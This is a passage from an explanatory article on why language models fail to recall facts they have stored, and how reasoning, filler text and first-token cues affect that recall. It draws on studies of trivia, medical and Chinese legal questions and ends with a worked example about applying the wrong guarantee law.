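| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |

An encoding failure corresponds to missing knowledge. Among the 13 models tested, these failures were much less common in larger models, falling from 85% of facts in the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma3 to 23% in the 27-billion version. Leading models such as GPT-5 had stored nearly all the facts, but even with reasoning they could not recall 11–12% of them.

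In models trained to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not state directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not stored. If reasoning mainly helped by giving models another chance to guess, the two rates would probably be closer.

Rare facts were much harder to recall than to store. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. Without reasoning, it could recall 63.3% of the stored facts from the least visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most visited. A model may likewise have stored a rarely cited statute but fail to recall it, though the statute could also have been missing from the training data.

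The method's main weakness is that it counts a fact as stored if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. Without reasoning, GPT-5 knew 82.9% of its stored facts when tested only on the ordinary questions, and 74% when tested only on the reversed ones. Someone who only asks who played bass would therefore encounter fewer recall failures than the profiles suggest. The passage could also help a model guess a name it had not stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

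### Can reasoning make up for missing knowledge?

The comparison of quick and reasoned answers suggests that reasoning cannot make up for missing knowledge, while the profiles suggest that it can help models recall many facts. Both can be true if some wrong quick answers come from missing knowledge and others from a failure to recall facts the model has learned.

Suppose reasoning corrects 50% of a model's wrong quick answers when the model has stored the relevant fact, and 10% when it has not. If a small model has stored the facts behind 20% of its wrong quick answers, reasoning will correct 18% of them (0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10%). If a large model has stored the facts behind 90% of its wrong quick answers, reasoning will correct 46%.

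Reasoning also makes some correct answers wrong. If the small model gets half its quick answers right and reasoning makes a fifth of those wrong, its accuracy falls by 1 point once the answers that reasoning corrects are included. If the large model starts at 70% and reasoning makes a twentieth of its correct answers wrong, its accuracy rises by about 10 points. The same process can therefore produce both the drops in accuracy that Yang and colleagues found and the recoveries that Calderon and colleagues found.

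The models in the two studies fit this explanation. All the models Yang and colleagues tested had at most 100 billion parameters, and several had fewer than 4 billion. Such small models probably lack many of the facts they need.

The effect of reasoning also depends on training. QwQ, the only one of the 15 models trained specifically to reason at length, gained 10.5 points in law, while Qwen 32B, a model of the same size from the same developer, lost 2.3. Part of QwQ's gain may reflect an artificially low starting point, since a model trained to reason may do unusually badly when it can give only a letter. But Calderon and colleagues found a similar difference. Prompting Gemma3 to reason step by step made it more likely to answer correctly at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to do so consistently. Models trained to reason improved on both measures.

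Even reasoning models may not reason by default in the way that best helps them recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that four such models did better on trivia when simply told to think step by step. Further training improved their recall.

The question format probably also contributes. Multiple-choice questions list the right answer among the options, so the model only has to recognise it, which leaves fewer answers that reasoning could help it recall. In the profile tests, reversed questions were harder than ordinary ones when the model had to produce the answer, but not when it could choose from a list.

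### How reasoning helps a model remember

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied why reasoning would help a model answer a simple factual question, which doesn't need several steps of logic. The researchers put 2,000 factual questions to models whose reasoning they could switch on and off, including Gemini 2.5 Flash.

One experiment replaced Gemini's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. The repeated sentence contained no information, so the extra computation must have helped. Extending the filler further eventually lowered the scores, and filler never helped as much as real reasoning.

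The rest of the benefit came largely from related facts that the model recalled while reasoning. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed statements that gave away the answer, and gave the list to the model with reasoning switched off, which recovered most of the benefit.

But the model can also invent such facts. Reasoning that contained a false intermediate fact was substantially more likely to end in a wrong answer. This may be one way reasoning turns correct answers into wrong ones, though the questions on which a model invents facts may also be harder. A model answering a legal question could reach a wrong answer in the same way if it first recalls the wrong statute.

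### What a first token can recover

*On the Tip of the Tongue* provides separate evidence of recall failure. The researchers gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer to trivia questions and let them finish. On questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. Giving them a random token instead lowered accuracy, so the benefit didn't come merely from having the answer started.

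A correct first token also reveals part of the answer. But when the researchers compared correct openings with equally likely wrong ones of the same type, the models continued the correct ones more confidently, which suggests that they recognised correct openings they had not produced themselves. The models' own reasoning also corrected most of the errors that the first token corrected.

The cue helped less in Russian, where the first token is often a single letter, than in English. This could make recall failures hard to compare across languages. The cue also can't serve as a practical fix, because someone has to know the correct answer to supply the token. When the researchers tried different first characters without using the correct answer, accuracy improved little because the models still ranked their own wrong openings higher.

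### Evidence from law and medicine

No published study appears to have applied the full set of profiles to statutes or medical facts. Calderon and colleagues designed their process to work with other collections of text, and a complete test of one leading model costs about $500. A legal version could give a model the articles before a provision and ask it to continue the text, then ask what the provision requires and which article contains it. Its designers would have to track amendments, because the original study used only facts that do not change.

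Demir found that models could often match a bare case citation to its holding, which suggests that they store more case law than they can recite. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) offers indirect evidence of a similar gap in medicine. After further training on a single field, a model's score on open trivia questions fell from 65.0 to 44.0, while its scores on the multiple-choice benchmarks MedMCQA and MMLU stayed stable or rose slightly. The model seems to have lost recall rather than stored facts. But the trivia questions and the multiple-choice benchmarks cover different facts, so the comparison doesn't prove that the model could still recognise what it had stopped recalling. If the effect is real, training a specialist tool could make some general facts harder to recall without erasing them.

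The closest legal parallel is *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, which covers Chinese civil cases decided after the Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. Nine models received the facts and the plaintiff's claims and had to identify the provisions that applied. The score is the number of correct provisions, in the correct version, divided by the number that either the model or the court selected. With their stronger reasoning settings, all nine models scored above 0.70 on cases under the new law and below 0.25 on cases under the old law.

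The researchers then tested the knowledge separately. When shown a provision, the models identified whether it came from the Civil Code or an older statute 88% to 100% of the time. They also correctly answered more than 80% of 16 questions about when each law applies. The researchers conclude that the models have the legal knowledge but don't apply it properly.

That conclusion is plausible, but the tests were multiple-choice, and a model that recognises an old provision among the options might still fail to recall it when it reads a case. There were also only 16 questions about when each law applies, so a score of 80% has a standard error of 10 percentage points.

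More reasoning did not consistently help. On old-law cases, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.021 without reasoning to 0.237 at its high reasoning setting, while Qwen3-30B's fell from 0.292 to 0.020. Claude Opus 4.6 scored below 0.03 at every setting. A weak hint about the timing of the law raised GPT-5.4's score at the high setting to 0.416 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from at most 0.146 to about 0.5. The hint could have helped the models retrieve a stored rule or apply one they had already retrieved.

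### One legal error under each method

Suppose a man guaranteed his friend's loan in 2016, in a contract that did not specify the type of guarantee. The friend stopped paying, and the case reached court in 2023. Under Article 19 of the Guarantee Law, in force in 2016, the man is jointly liable, so the lender can demand payment from him directly. Under Article 686 of the Civil Code, the lender would normally have to pursue the friend first. A model applies the Civil Code and answers that the lender should start with the friend.

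A classifier like the one Thapa and colleagues built, but trained on legal questions, would probably label this question reasoning-heavy because it contains a story and depends on the order of events. The mistake would then count as a reasoning error, even if the model had never stored the Guarantee Law.

Scoring the steps could also suggest that the mistake was one of reasoning. The model states Article 686 correctly, so the Knowledge Index could be high, while the probability of the right answer would fall as the model applied the wrong law. But if the model had also written that the Civil Code governs every case decided after 2021, the index would drop, and the same mistake would look more like a lack of knowledge.

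If the model correctly said that the man was jointly liable when it had to answer immediately, but got this wrong after reasoning, the reasoning introduced the error. If it was wrong both times, Yang and colleagues would conclude that it lacked the relevant knowledge, although it might only have failed to recall it.

To profile the fact, a tester would give the model the text leading up to Article 19 and ask it to continue. If the model could neither continue the text nor answer the questions about the article, that would be an encoding failure. If it could continue the text but not answer the questions, even with reasoning, that would be a recall failure. The tester would have to repeat this for the rule that determines which law governs a 2016 contract. If the model could state both rules, none of the five profiles would describe the error, because they cover only whether a model can state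 a fact. The tester could then put both rules in the prompt and see whether the model still chose the Civil Code.
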